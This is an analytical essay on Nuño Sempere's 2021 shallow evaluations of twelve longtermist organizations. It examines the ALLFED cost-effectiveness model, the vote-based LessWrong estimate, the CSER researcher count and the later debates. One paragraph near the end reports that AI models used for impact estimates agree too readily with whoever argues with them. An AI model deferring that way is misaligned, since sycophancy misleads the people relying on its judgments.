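# Nuño Sempere's 2021 "Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations"

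## What the post set out to do and how it was made

The forecaster Nuño Sempere published *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) on 24 June 2021. The forum is a discussion site for people who try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Sempere assessed twelve organizations that hope to improve the long-run future, and wanted to see whether numbers would help. He did the work for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit led by Ozzie Gooen that studies forecasting and builds forecasting software.

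Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its supporters often try to reduce the risk of human extinction, which would prevent all later generations from existing. Charities that do this work are hard to assess. GiveWell, the best-known charity evaluator in effective altruism, works mostly on global health, where it can estimate how much an anti-malaria charity spends for each life it saves. There is no similar count of lives saved for an organization that tries to make a catastrophe slightly less likely, and if the catastrophe never happens, nobody can tell whether the organization helped prevent it.

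Sempere hoped only that reasoning built on explicit predictions might be more reliable than the looser kinds people already use to choose among these organizations. He did not end up with GiveWell-style estimates or a ranking, and he said so in the post's second paragraph.

### Sempere's ties to the organizations

Sempere came to QURI from forecasting and independent research. In 2020 he was a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, one of the twelve organizations evaluated. He also competed in CSET-Foretell, a forecasting tournament run by another of the twelve, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. CSET-Foretell is separate from Foretold, the site where he recorded the post's predictions. According to the *Team achievements* page of his forecasting team, Samotsvety, the team won the 2020 and 2021 seasons, and Sempere placed in the top five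 in 2020 and second in 2021.

He declared neither tie in the post, though he linked to a review of FHI's 2020 summer fellowship and asked how valuable CSET-Foretell was. He answered that he could not tell whether the tournament's predictions would ever influence a real decision, which did not favor its hosts. Still, in an evaluation of grants that he published the same month, he left out five grants because of a perceived conflict of interest.

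### The format and the twelve organizations

Each section opens with an epistemic status, in which Sempere states how sure he is and why. These are unusually blunt. In the one for FHI, he writes that the section "arguably shouldn't exist", because FHI was too large to evaluate in a short time. He then lists the questions one would have to answer to quantify the organization's impact. He wrote new questions for each organization, from a single question for one research center to a dozen or more for FHI. He gives tentative answers of very different lengths, and usually ends with a short conclusion.

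Sempere embedded images of 27 predictions, all his own, from the forecasting site Foretold. He used a script to add them to the site from a Google document because entering them one at a time "would be kind of a pain". He preferred Foretold to Metaculus, a larger public forecasting site, partly because getting questions approved on Metaculus takes time and he needed only his own forecasts.

| Organization | What it does |
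|---|---|
| **Main text** | |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | Researches how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war |
| All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations (APPGFG) | Promotes the interests of future generations in the UK Parliament |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Studies extinction-level risks at the University of Cambridge |
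| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Advises US policymakers on technology, from Georgetown University |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Runs campaigns, conferences and grants on risks to humanity |
| LessWrong | Hosts online discussion of reasoning and AI alignment |
| Rethink Priorities | Does research, at first largely on animals, later also on longtermism |
| Simon Institute for Long-Term Governance | Works on long-term policy; new in 2021 |
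| 80,000 Hours | Gives career advice |
| **Appendix** | |
| Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) | Researches ways to prevent suffering on an enormous scale |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Studies humanity's long-term prospects at Oxford |
| Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | Does academic philosophy and economics on how to do the most good |

The appendix holds the three evaluations about which Sempere felt less sure.

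Two rules kept the list short. Sempere mostly skipped organizations that Larks, a pseudonymous EA Forum author, already covered in a yearly review of AI safety research and charities, though he included FLI, CLR and FHI, which Larks had written about. He also skipped "meta" organizations, a term he did not define. His examples are largely funders and support services, among them the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy (then the largest funder of longtermist work, since renamed Coefficient Giving) and the hostel once known as the EA Hotel. A strict reading of the term might also have excluded 80,000 Hours, which works largely by steering people toward other organizations.

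A footnote lists further omissions with a reason for each. Alpenglow, which had recently renamed itself the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had too little information online. The only reason given for the Center for Applied Rationality is "Private." Sempere planned to evaluate QURI itself at the end of the year. He was least sure about leaving out the Center for Election Science, which promotes better voting systems. He said he did so partly because of time limits and partly because its path to impact was "too solid", while most of the others worked in "an impenetrable fog". He dismissed the Qualia Research Institute because its path to impact "appears implausible and overly ambitious", which is itself a negative evaluation, and he gave no argument for it.

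### Why no ranking came out

Sempere wrote that ranking the organizations would require settling and quantifying the remaining uncertainties about each, then converting all their impacts into a common unit. The uncertainties are wide, but his own example suggests that they hinder a ranking less than one might think.

Suppose that organization A yields between 1 and 10⁶ units of value per unit of resources, and organization B between 0.01 and 10³. The ranges overlap heavily, and Sempere would still pick A. He did not say what sort of ranges he meant. Read them as 90% ranges for two independent lognormal quantities, meaning that the logarithm of each follows a bell curve. Counting in powers of ten:

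- A centers on 3, with a standard deviation of 3/1.645 ≈ 1.82.
- B centers on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 2.5/1.645 ≈ 1.52.
- The difference centers on 2.5, with a standard deviation of √(1.82² + 1.52²) ≈ 2.37.

Zero is therefore about 1.05 standard deviations below the center of the difference, so A beats B about 85% of the time, which is reliable enough for a donor to use. The weakest assumption is that the two estimates are independent, and it probably understates the case for A. If both figures depend on some shared unknown, such as how much research of any kind helps, the errors partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms, A beats B about 93% of the time.

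The example assumes that somebody has already measured A and B in the same units. Sempere suggested a few possible units. "Quality-adjusted research projects" would capture how efficiently an organization produces good research, but equally good research in two fields may do very different amounts of good. A "microtopia" is a millionth of the value of an ideal longtermist utopia, a definition he credited to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, citing "oral lore". This unit applies to everything, but the evaluator has to work out what fraction of utopia an organization such as a parliamentary lobbying group has secured. Alternatively, an evaluator could drop the pairwise comparison and ask whether each organization beats a threshold, such as the last dollar that Open Philanthropy would spend on longtermist work.

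Sempere (2021) had used a similar unit three months earlier in *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*, which estimated the value of ten prize-winning posts from 2017 and 2018, and of the projects behind them, in quality-adjusted research papers. One unit stood for a particularly valuable paper, a thousandth for a good blog post, and a thousand or more for a foundational work such as Claude Shannon's on information theory. The grants from a 2017 donor lottery had the highest estimate, at 0.5 to 4 units, and Larks's 2018 review got 0.04 to 0.8. One organization's hiring round got a negative estimate because of the time applicants had spent on it.

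These estimates let Sempere say which of two projects he would rather have, as he intended, but the unit worked only within a field. He left comparisons between fields for later, and measured a conference and a fundraising drive in dollars instead. He also flagged an odd result. He had put a new hire at ALLFED at 10 to 50 thousandths of a unit per month, while his figures for an AI safety organization implied only 2 to 15. He wrote that ALLFED might really have been about five times as productive when it was starting out, or the numbers might just be imprecise. A reader can't tell which, and the same doubt would apply to any ranking of the twelve organizations.

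### How far Sempere trusted the results

Sempere warned readers not to take the evaluations too seriously or use them in real decisions as they stood. He also reported his error rate on two similar posts, which is rarer than giving such a warning.

Commenters had found three significant mistakes in the ten evaluations in Sempere's post on prize winners. Misha Yagudin pointed out that a hiring round had taught the organization running it a good deal and had apparently helped persuade it to move to London, none of which Sempere had counted. Sempere had also thought that a post criticizing the climate charity Cool Earth had little influence, but the commenter Khorton had often seen people cite it. Michael Aird, a researcher, noted that a donor lottery report could have done harm if it drew people to ALLFED who would have done better elsewhere. Sempere called this error rate "quite brutal" and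 said it was only a lower bound, since commenters may have missed other mistakes.

The other was Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which looked at what had become of people and projects that the fund had paid for. He searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and sorted 23 grants, worth $803,650 in all:

| Outcome | Grants |
|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 |
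| As successful as expected | 5 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 |
| Not successful | 3 |
| Very little information | 6 |

He later counted two significant mistakes and half a dozen minor ones in this evaluation of 24 grants (his own table has 23). That looks much better than three in ten, but far fewer people could find his mistakes, because he published only two of the individual evaluations and showed the rest privately to some of the fund's managers.

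If the evaluations of the twelve organizations had error rates like these, between one and four would contain a significant mistake. I lean toward the upper end, because an organization is larger and more complicated to judge than a blog post.

When the commenter Brian Tan asked how long the work had taken, Sempere guessed two weeks to a month, not full time. He regretted not having recorded it and could not remember how he had split the time between organizations. Even a full working month would average less than two days per organization.

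### What the post was for

Aird, who then worked for two of the twelve organizations, Rethink Priorities and FHI, asked in the comments what the post was meant to achieve. He listed some possibilities: guiding small donors, guiding large ones, helping people choose employers, giving the organizations feedback, holding them to account, or just testing whether this kind of evaluation is possible. He had noticed that Sempere rarely discussed whether an organization could use more money, which would be an odd omission if the post was meant to advise donors.

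Sempere answered "Yep" to the last possibility. He had not written the post for small donors but did not mind if they used it. For large donations, he thought it might inform the research a donor would commission before giving, and that spending $5,000 to $10,000 on a better version could plausibly improve a $50,000 donation by more than 10 to 20%. Feedback was welcome but secondary, and accountability was "not really" a goal. He also wanted to show what QURI could do, learn about the field, and improve the methods for making many predictions at once.

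Gooen cared less about funding decisions under $1 million than about where talented people and very large sums would go. In the longer run, he wanted others to do most of this evaluation work, perhaps one or two small organizations independent of the big ones. Independence is hard to achieve in such a small field. QURI relied on grants from longtermist funders, and Foresight Institute's 2026 profile *Ozzie Gooen* describes it as sponsored by Rethink Priorities.

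Gooen later mentioned another purpose, which Sempere had not listed. He wrote that some organizations had poor reputations among insiders, but newcomers had no way of knowing this and could easily join them. He wanted systems that would make negative information public, and the post was partly a test of that.

Eight days before the post appeared, Sempere (2021) wrote in *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community be?* that he had kept most of his grant evaluations private because a wrong judgment could do disproportionate harm to the person evaluated. But organizations and public figures seemed to him "fair game". He was undecided about letting them respond before publication, which might give readers a more accurate picture but "adds a lot of overhead".

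A reply to *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community be?* argued that whether to publish a negative verdict should depend on how thoroughly the evaluator has looked. If a quick search doesn't turn up a grantee's book, the project may have failed, or the author may have cancer. Once the evaluator has talked to the grantee and seen their best results, publishing a negative verdict is nearly always fine. I find this persuasive, and it counts against the June post, which published negative verdicts after a shallow search. But an organization usually has a website and staff who can respond, and several people with inside knowledge did respond within days.

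### One rubric or many

Sempere wondered whether he should have judged every organization by the same rubric, with criteria such as leadership, the ability to spot talent and operational capacity. Aird thought tailored questions were reasonable because the organizations differ in how they hope to have an impact and how they could do harm. As a compromise, he suggested using the same few broad headings for every organization (how important, tractable and neglected the problem is) and putting the specific questions under them.

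A shared rubric would have let readers compare the organizations without a common unit of impact. But it would mostly have compared how well run they are, and a well-run organization can spend years on something that does not matter. The tailored questions address what matters in each case, but their answers are not directly comparable.

### Why nobody took over

Two years later, the independent evaluators that Gooen had hoped for still did not exist. Eevee (2023) asked the EA Forum *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects* and got many answers.

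Gooen pointed out that a handful of funders supply most longtermist funding, whereas GiveWell serves many small donors, and that for years funding had not been the main constraint. The commenter Jason added that evaluators do best with established charities, stable programs and a field that changes slowly enough for a review to stay valid. Longtermism mostly lacks these conditions. Joel Becker had taken early steps toward creating an evaluator and found funders uninterested, though Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, said he would love to fund one if he expected it to be done well.

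Other answers were about the people involved. Larks, who had done a version of the job for years, described it as a huge amount of somewhat painful work with little sign of whom it helped. Gooen thought most people capable of doing it preferred to work at Open Philanthropy or directly in the field. He also saw too little candor in a field where so many people are on friendly terms. Sempere broadly agreed and added that it had been a mistake not to invest more in evaluation seven years earlier.

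The deepest disagreement was over whether longtermist organizations can be evaluated at all. The commenter CEvans argued that longtermist work has no concrete feedback loops, so any evaluation would rely on the evaluator's worldview without acknowledging it. Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of pandemics, replied that this was much too strong, because his team can check whether it identifies known viruses in sequencing data. CEvans accepted the example but answered that it still takes a long chain of guesses to get from that result to a lower risk of catastrophe.

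I think both are right about different things. A common unit would have to depend on CEvans's chain of guesses. But much of what Sempere could not find out in 2021 was more ordinary, such as an organization's budget, how many full-time staff it had, or what it had done that year. An evaluator could collect all of that without settling anything about the far future.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, was already attempting such evaluations, mainly on climate change and nuclear war. Tom Barnes, who worked on them, described its method as somewhere between rules of thumb and GiveWell-style modeling, depending on what each cause allowed.

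## Judgments built on numerical estimates: ALLFED and LessWrong

Two of the twelve evaluations, those of ALLFED and LessWrong, come close to measuring impact. Sempere could put his own numbers into ALLFED's existing model. He had no model for LessWrong, so he built a rough one from the site's vote counts.

### How ALLFED's model works

ALLFED mainly worries that smoke from burning cities or ash from a volcano could block the sun for years. Its main answer is resilient foods, which need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, sugar made from plant fiber, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. ALLFED founder David Denkenberger's *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* (2018) makes a quantitative case for them. He built its model in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool in which each cell can hold a range, so that uncertainty carries through to the result.

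1. The model starts with the yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war, and of a smaller shock that removes about 10% of the world's food production. Denkenberger put the smaller shock at 3% a year.
2. It then estimates how much of the value of humanity's long-term future each event would destroy, for example because civilization collapses and never recovers. The average estimates were 17% for the war and 5% for the smaller shock.
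3. Next comes the share of that loss that about $100 million of planning and research would avert: 17% for the war and 25% for the smaller shock. Denkenberger took off a few percent in case a known backup plan encouraged countries to build larger arsenals.
4. Multiplying these figures by the number of years the plans stay useful, and dividing by their cost, gives the fraction of the future saved per dollar.
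5. A second model produces the same figure for AI safety, meaning research to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. It uses the chance of such a catastrophe, the share of it that an extra researcher would avert, and what the researcher costs.

Guesstimate draws a random value from every range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Resilient foods were more cost-effective than AI safety in about 95% of the draws for the next dollar donated, though the post's results section gives about 90%. For the hundred-millionth dollar, the last one of a $100 million program, the share was about 60%. The drop comes from an assumption of logarithmic returns, under which a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the total already spent. The next dollar for resilient foods was estimated to be 300 times as cost-effective as one for AI safety, and the hundred-millionth only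 three times.

The 95% is how often food comes out ahead if the inputs are right. Several of the most important inputs came from a survey that Denkenberger sent to 31 global catastrophe researchers. Seven answered, including Denkenberger himself.

### Sempere's 50% and 15%

With Sempere's own estimates in the model, the chance that marginal money does more good in resilient foods than in AI safety fell to roughly 50%. For $100 million it fell to 15%. He endorsed the first figure but said only that he would probably go higher on the second.

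The model's structure suggests a reason. In Denkenberger's results, going from the next dollar to the hundred-millionth divides food's advantage over AI safety by 100 and lowers the confidence from 90% to 60%. If the logarithm of that advantage follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 1.9 powers of ten. With the same spread, a hundredfold drop lowers Sempere's 50% to 15%. So if his 15% refers to the last dollar of the $100 million, it follows almost mechanically from his first figure and the assumption of logarithmic returns. Anyone who accepts the 50% but finds 15% too low probably doubts that returns fall so fast. That doubt is reasonable, since a program that has to pay for pilot plants may achieve little with its first million.

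By the same arithmetic, the fall from 90% to 50% means that Sempere's inputs cut the relative value of resilient foods about 300-fold, so the two men were further apart than the percentages make it seem.

The original 95% now looked untrustworthy to him. But he also treated his own run as a stress test, and the cause did better in it than he expected. An even chance of beating AI safety, which many longtermists considered the top priority, is a strong result for a cause few people had heard of.

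Sempere also noticed that his estimates of the chance of a catastrophe in one year were inconsistent with his estimates for a century, perhaps because he was reluctant to go below 1% even for a single year. A 1% annual chance compounds to 63% over a century. He mostly worked backward from his figures for the century.

### The argument over preparation

Denkenberger replied in the comments two days after the post appeared. His model assumed that $30 million to $200 million of preparation would avert 3% to 50% of the long-term damage from a nuclear war. Sempere had assumed that preparation would cost $50 million to $50 billion and avert 0% to 5% of that damage. In his notes he cited the Manhattan Project and the F-35 fighter as projects whose costs grew enormously.

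Part of the difference came from a misunderstanding about cost. Sempere had pictured factories running and supply chains in place before any disaster. Denkenberger explained that his figure excluded the cost of scaling up, which countries would do after a disaster, for instance by converting paper factories. He added that scaling up might save money. He estimated that a world with only stored food would spend about $90 trillion on it, and about 10% of people would survive. With resilient foods at $2.50 per dry kilogram, spending would fall to about $20 trillion and 97% would survive.

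Another part was a misreading of the model's percentages, which apply only to the damage done by the war. Sempere had taken them as shares of humanity's entire future and objected that affecting 3% to 50% of it would be very hard. In Denkenberger's example, war has a 10% chance of happening in the next 30 years and would reduce long-term potential by 10%. Averting half of that loss gains 10% × 10% × 50%, or 0.5 percentage points.

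Sempere replied that he thought he had gotten this wrong. He raised his range to 0–15% and corrected the spreadsheet but not the post, so the published 50% and 15% are still based on the misreading. He said the correction changed his estimates only slightly.

Sempere and Denkenberger still disagreed. For the cheaper program that Denkenberger had in mind, Sempere guessed that his own figures should be two to ten times lower, which puts the top of his range between 1.5% and 7.5%, compared with about 12% for the middle of Denkenberger's range. Sempere expected preparations to fail in part, or to be ignored or forgotten. He asked Denkenberger to imagine having $100 million in 1980 and knowing that a pandemic or a financial crisis would come within a century, without knowing any details. He thought it unlikely that the money could have made COVID-19 or the 2008 crisis more than 10% better.

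Denkenberger replied that governments had already put billions into preparing for pandemics, but he could find no preparation for feeding populations through a catastrophe lasting several years. The first money spent on a neglected problem should go further. He also wanted to use some of the money to brief institutions again as their staff changed.

His first point is good, but it only partly answers the analogy. Money spent in 1980 would have had to produce plans that somebody still remembered 40 years later, however neglected the problem was at the start. The model already accounts for forgetting through the number of years the plans stay useful, so Sempere may have counted it twice.

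### Doubts about ALLFED's competence

The model does not measure how well ALLFED does its work. Sempere was at first inclined to trust the organization's expertise, but some colleagues and collaborators told him they did not find it particularly competent or think its work was high quality. He gave no names or examples, so readers have little to go on and ALLFED had nothing specific to answer. But he did say where the impression came from, and he asked for independent experts to check it. He also considered ALLFED's work on COVID-19 a bit of a distraction.

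Sempere also complained that he had asked ALLFED about its budget and number of staff and received no answer. Denkenberger could find no such inquiry. Sempere then wrote that this was most likely his own fault, because he had probably confused ALLFED's .info domain with the .org one. Denkenberger said that ALLFED had tried to buy the .org domain, but it was not for sale. The complaint stayed in the post, so readers who skip the comments may think ALLFED is secretive.

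Aird broadly agreed with the evaluation, though competence had not stood out to him as a major worry. He found ALLFED's cost-effectiveness estimates hard to believe, but saw no obvious flaw in them apart from their reliance on the survey. He thought the evaluation had missed a large part of ALLFED's value, the training it gave people. Sempere had asked whether ALLFED was good for its many team members and volunteers, but did not answer. Aird guessed that it was, but pointed out that poor training could teach bad research habits or keep people on a topic that was not the best use of their time.

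### What later reviewers made of the model

In 2022, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues published the model in a peer-reviewed journal with a stronger result. Their paper, *Long term cost effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, reports two versions, one with inputs from an enlarged survey and one with inputs that Anders Sandberg chose. The table shows the estimated probability under each version that resilient foods are more cost-effective than AI safety.

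| Version | Next dollar | Last dollar of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Denkenberger, 2018 | about 95% | about 60% |
| Sandberg, 2018 | about 100% | about 80% |
| Sempere, 2021 | about 50% | 15% (not endorsed) |
| Survey version, 2022 | about 98% | about 84% |
| Sandberg's version, 2022 | about 99% | about 93% |

One input, the annual probability of nuclear war, had become more cautious. In 2018, a commenter objected that an upper bound of 7% implied a war every 14 years. The 2022 paper took account of 47 years without an accidental war, and its upper figure was 2%.

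Other inputs moved in the opposite direction. The survey's average for how much of the long-term future a nuclear war would destroy rose from 17% to 42%. The number of replies had grown from seven to eight, but the new reply can't explain the rise, because it would have had to be over 200%. The paper drew directly on the answers instead of fitting smooth curves to them, which may account for some of the change. If so, a central number in the model depends heavily on the method used to process eight opinions, four of which came from people affiliated with ALLFED.

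Using the paper's averages, nuclear war in the survey version contributes 0.6% × 42% × 30%, or about 0.08% of the future's value for each year of being prepared. The smaller food shocks contribute 3% × 13% × 30%, or about 0.12%, which brings the total to the 0.2% a year that the paper reports. In Sandberg's version the smaller shocks hardly matter and the total is 0.008%, a twenty-fifth as much. The two versions end up with similar cost-effectiveness largely because Sandberg assumed that preparation costs half as much and stays useful for about 75 years instead of 20, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

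In 2023, at least the model received the independent expert review that Sempere had asked for. The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, chose this paper, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, for its first evaluation. david_reinstein (2023), in *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, named the evaluators as the cost-effectiveness analyst Alex Bates, the applied probabilist Anca Hanea and the political scientist Scott Janzwood. In the published evaluation, they gave the paper overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100, respectively.

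Bates considered the topic extremely important, but thought it premature to move money away from AI safety based on this paper. His main objection resembled Sempere's. He called it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent about 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war, and noted that the model assumed distribution chains would survive. The authors conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it, which supports Sempere's doubts about cost.

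Bates also questioned the comparison with AI safety, because a mediocre case for food could look excellent beside a poor case for AI. He wanted a comparison with doing nothing, since markets would push producers toward resilient foods in a famine anyway. *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* similarly argues that rationing, cutting waste and feeding people with crops meant for animals would all happen to some extent once food ran short.

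The authors replied that they wanted to attract more money to resilient foods, not to take it from AI safety. They also found resilient foods about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the last dollar that Open Philanthropy would spend on longtermist work. With a gap that large, an error in the inputs seems more likely to me than a funder overlooking such a good opportunity.

### ALLFED in 2025 and 2026

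ALLFED appealed for support on the EA Forum in November 2024 and has continued to publish. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to supply food after a nuclear winter or infrastructure collapse. By 2026 Sempere had reportedly come to respect the organization more.

However, the comparison with AI safety is now dated. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated the value of the next dollar on the assumption that people had spent under $1 million on preparing resilient foods, and the total has grown since. They also valued AI safety as if the field would receive $3 billion. It now looks likely to get much more, which makes an extra dollar there less valuable. But they pointed out that AI able to do every human task would end the usefulness of food preparations, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology.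 If that happens in five years, preparations that would have been useful for 20 are worth about a quarter as much.

### LessWrong: 17 researcher-years from votes

Most of the research posted on LessWrong comes from people it does not employ. Sempere estimated how much research the site was responsible for by counting the votes readers cast on posts in 2020, about 40,000, and treating every 100 votes as two weeks of a researcher's time. That makes 800 weeks, which he converted to 200 months, or about 17 years. The site had around six full-time-equivalent staff, so each appeared to account for nearly three researcher-years. Sempere had formed his intuitions first, and he described his graphs of the site's activity as a sanity check on them.

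At this rate, each vote stands for 48 minutes of research. A post with 200 votes counts for twice as much as one with 100, whatever it contains. A larger readership also makes the site look more productive, even if nobody writes more. Sempere counted voters instead of using karma, the site's weighted score, because the data were easier to get. He gave no evidence for the two-week figure.

Halving or quartering the rate shows how much the estimate depends on it. The last column gives the share of the research that would have to exist only because of LessWrong for the site to generate one researcher-year per FTE.

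| 100 votes equal | Researcher-years | Per FTE | Share that must depend on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 16.7 | 2.8 | 36% |
| One week | 8.3 | 1.4 | 72% |
| Half a week | 4.2 | 0.7 | Out of reach |

Sempere concluded that LessWrong produced substantially more than one FTE of research per FTE. At the rate he used, this conclusion holds even if more than half of the posts would have appeared elsewhere. At half that rate, it holds only if most of the posts depended on the site, and at a quarter, it fails. He recognized that the share of posts that depended on the site was a key question, but did not estimate it.

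He did supply some evidence on it. About a quarter of the most upvoted posts of 2018 came from employees of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, and they would presumably have done much of that work anyway. But of the 14 people who had joined since the start of 2019 and earned more than 500 karma, only about three belonged to organizations associated with effective altruism. It is less obvious where else the other 11 or so would have published or found readers.

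The commenter steve2152 described such a case. When he began posting on LessWrong in 2019, he had a full-time job, young children and no obviously relevant credentials. He got a lot of useful feedback, was working on AI safety full-time by 2021, and said he had no idea how he would have entered the field without the site. His account is weak evidence of how much the average user benefits. But a career like his could be worth more than many popular posts, and vote counts would hardly reflect it.

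The calculation also leaves out two things that would shift the result in opposite directions. The six FTEs don't include the authors' own time, and some of the staff's work benefits other sites, because their software also runs the EA Forum and the AI Alignment Forum.

### Later attempts at comparison

The figure of two weeks per 100 votes was one person's guess, and other people might have guessed very differently. In 2022, Sempere tested how much such judgments agree by asking six researchers to estimate the relative value of 15 research documents. Their estimates varied widely, and the same researcher could give inconsistent answers when the comparison took a different form. Later that year, Sempere offered $5,000 in prizes for numerical estimates of the career paths that 80,000 Hours recommended most highly.

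By 2026 people had begun using AI for some of this work. One EA Forum member had AI models estimate ALLFED's long-term impact. The models started from an earlier estimate for a hypothetical pilot project and assumed that an ordinary donation would reduce risk only a third as much per dollar. A commenter from ALLFED objected that an organization with so little money should still have better opportunities than the pilot. The forum member was open to having the models handle such feedback but wary of automating it fully, because the models agree too readily with whoever is arguing with them.

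## Judgments built on reading the work: CSER, CSET, the parliamentary group and FLI

Sempere judged four of the organizations by reading some of their work and listening to colleagues, without a model to adjust or votes to count. How much he read varied a lot. For CSET, he went through seven testimonies, mostly to committees of Congress, while for CSER he skimmed the past work of the people on its team page.

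### Sorting CSER's researchers

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) got the post's harshest verdict. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded it at Cambridge in 2012. A colleague had told Sempere that something "weird" was going on there, and he was surprised to find this was true. He sorted the researchers into three groups. He called people "aligned" if he judged their work valuable from a longtermist standpoint; the term doesn't refer to AI alignment.

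| Group | Researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | about 5 | 22% |
| Uncertain | about 4 | 17% |
| "Unaligned or unproductive" | about 14 | 61% |

The count excludes six support staff. If all four uncertain researchers are aligned, the aligned share rises to 39%. If none are, the last group grows to 78%. The aligned are a minority either way. They would become a majority, 12 of 23, if all four uncertain researchers were aligned and Sempere had also misjudged three of the 14 in the last group. Three errors in 14 is well within the error rates he reported for his earlier evaluations, although here all three would have to be in the same direction.

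Nobody can check for such mistakes, because Sempere named no one and gave no criteria. He was also the only rater. A second person could have sorted the same 23 people in an afternoon, and comparing the results would have shown whether they applied the categories the same way. The last category is especially hard to interpret because it combines two cases that a director would handle very differently: a prolific scientist working on what Sempere considers the wrong problem, and someone who has published almost nothing.

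The count also gives every researcher equal weight. On Sempere's earlier scale, a good blog post was worth a thousandth of a particularly valuable paper. With differences that large, five strong researchers could make CSER an excellent center, and the main loss from employing the other 14 would be their salaries. The count is more useful to a donor whose money would be spread evenly over the staff, since most of the donation would pay for work that Sempere did not value.

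How successful CSER seems depends heavily on the reader's values, as Cambridge's own account of the center shows. The University of Cambridge submitted *Existential Risk* to the UK's 2021 assessment of academic research to argue for CSER's influence, so the document is advocacy. One of its main examples is a 2014 Vatican workshop on climate change, co-organized by CSER's chair, the economist Partha Dasgupta, which contributed to a papal encyclical. Another is a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, written with FHI. The report suggested assessing risks before publishing some research, and OpenAI delayed publication of some of its results the next year. Somebody who thinks climate change could end civilization might consider the encyclical CSER's greatest success, while somebody who mainly fears AI would care much more about the report. Sempere did not say how he would rate either, and a head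 count does not account for them.

Commenters on the draft told Sempere that the assessment was "almost unfairly subjective." He included the objection in the section and invited readers to go through the team page and work out a percentage according to their own values.

### What "unmitigated inside view" meant

Sempere's epistemic status for CSER was "Unmitigated inside view." Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at CLR, had just written a post about how loosely people use the terms "inside view" and "outside view", and he tried to restate the label in plainer words. He guessed that Sempere was reporting how things seemed to him, without deferring to anyone or correcting for his own biases. Forecasters often take an outside view by asking how similar cases turned out, but Kokotajlo wrote that Sempere could hardly have meant only that he had not done this, because that was true of most of the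 sections.

Misha Yagudin offered a bet on the answer. He put 75% on Sempere roughly agreeing that the section's impressions relied on stories he told himself about which research directions were valuable, and that others might reasonably disagree. Yagudin also gave a 33% chance that Sempere had been careless and would admit he had no idea what he had meant.

Sempere's explanation differed from both. He said that CSER's leaders presumably thought the center valuable enough to keep working there and to use funding and talent. They probably knew more about it than he did, so he should have averaged his impression with theirs but had not. Kokotajlo replied that this seemed to apply to nearly every organization in the post. Sempere agreed, and said he had thought of it here because the evaluation was so negative. A month later he also confirmed that Yagudin's reading was correct.

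Kokotajlo was right, so if only the negative verdict carries a warning, readers will discount it and take the favorable ones at face value, even though both rest on the same kind of reading. Averaging in the leaders' opinions would not have helped much, though, because the leaders of almost any organization believe that it is worth running. Their opinions would raise all twelve evaluations and do little to distinguish them. And if Yagudin's interpretation is correct, much of the disagreement is about which research matters, and CSER's leaders could not settle that by knowing more about CSER.

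### CSER's silence and its later work

No commenter on the post identified themselves as CSER staff, and the center does not appear to have replied publicly elsewhere. That October, someone from CSER praised the parliamentary group in a comment on the group's report but did not mention Sempere's verdict.

The center has changed a good deal since. According to CSER's *About us*, it is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which launched in 2023. The historian Matthew Connelly became director in July 2023 (CSER, 2023). S.M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war among other things, succeeded him in March 2025 (Institute for Technology and Humanity, *Sonja Amadae*). In 2026 CSER and the University of Helsinki launched a free textbook and course on nuclear weapons. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* describes them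 as a way to help citizens take part in nuclear debates. Cambridge also has a master's degree in global risk, whose students it encourages to join CSER's research seminars, and a PhD program within the center.

Little of this affects whether Sempere sorted the researchers of 2021 correctly, but it makes his method a worse fit for CSER today. A center that trains students could do much of its good through people who never appear on its staff page. Longtermists would also disagree about CSER's new emphasis on public education about nuclear weapons, much as they do about the Vatican workshop.

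### CSET's testimony

Sempere had competed in a forecasting tournament run by CSET, a Georgetown think tank. He divided its work into testimony, research, media appearances, translations of Chinese policy documents, and forecasting. He focused mostly on the testimony, summarizing seven appearances on subjects such as AI in cyberattacks, content moderation, and competition with China. Two of the seven witnesses gave another affiliation. One of them gave OpenAI, and Sempere was not sure whether that witness's testimony should count toward CSET's impact.

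He found the testimonies thoughtful and good at explaining complicated subjects to legislators. He could not tell whether they had changed any policy.

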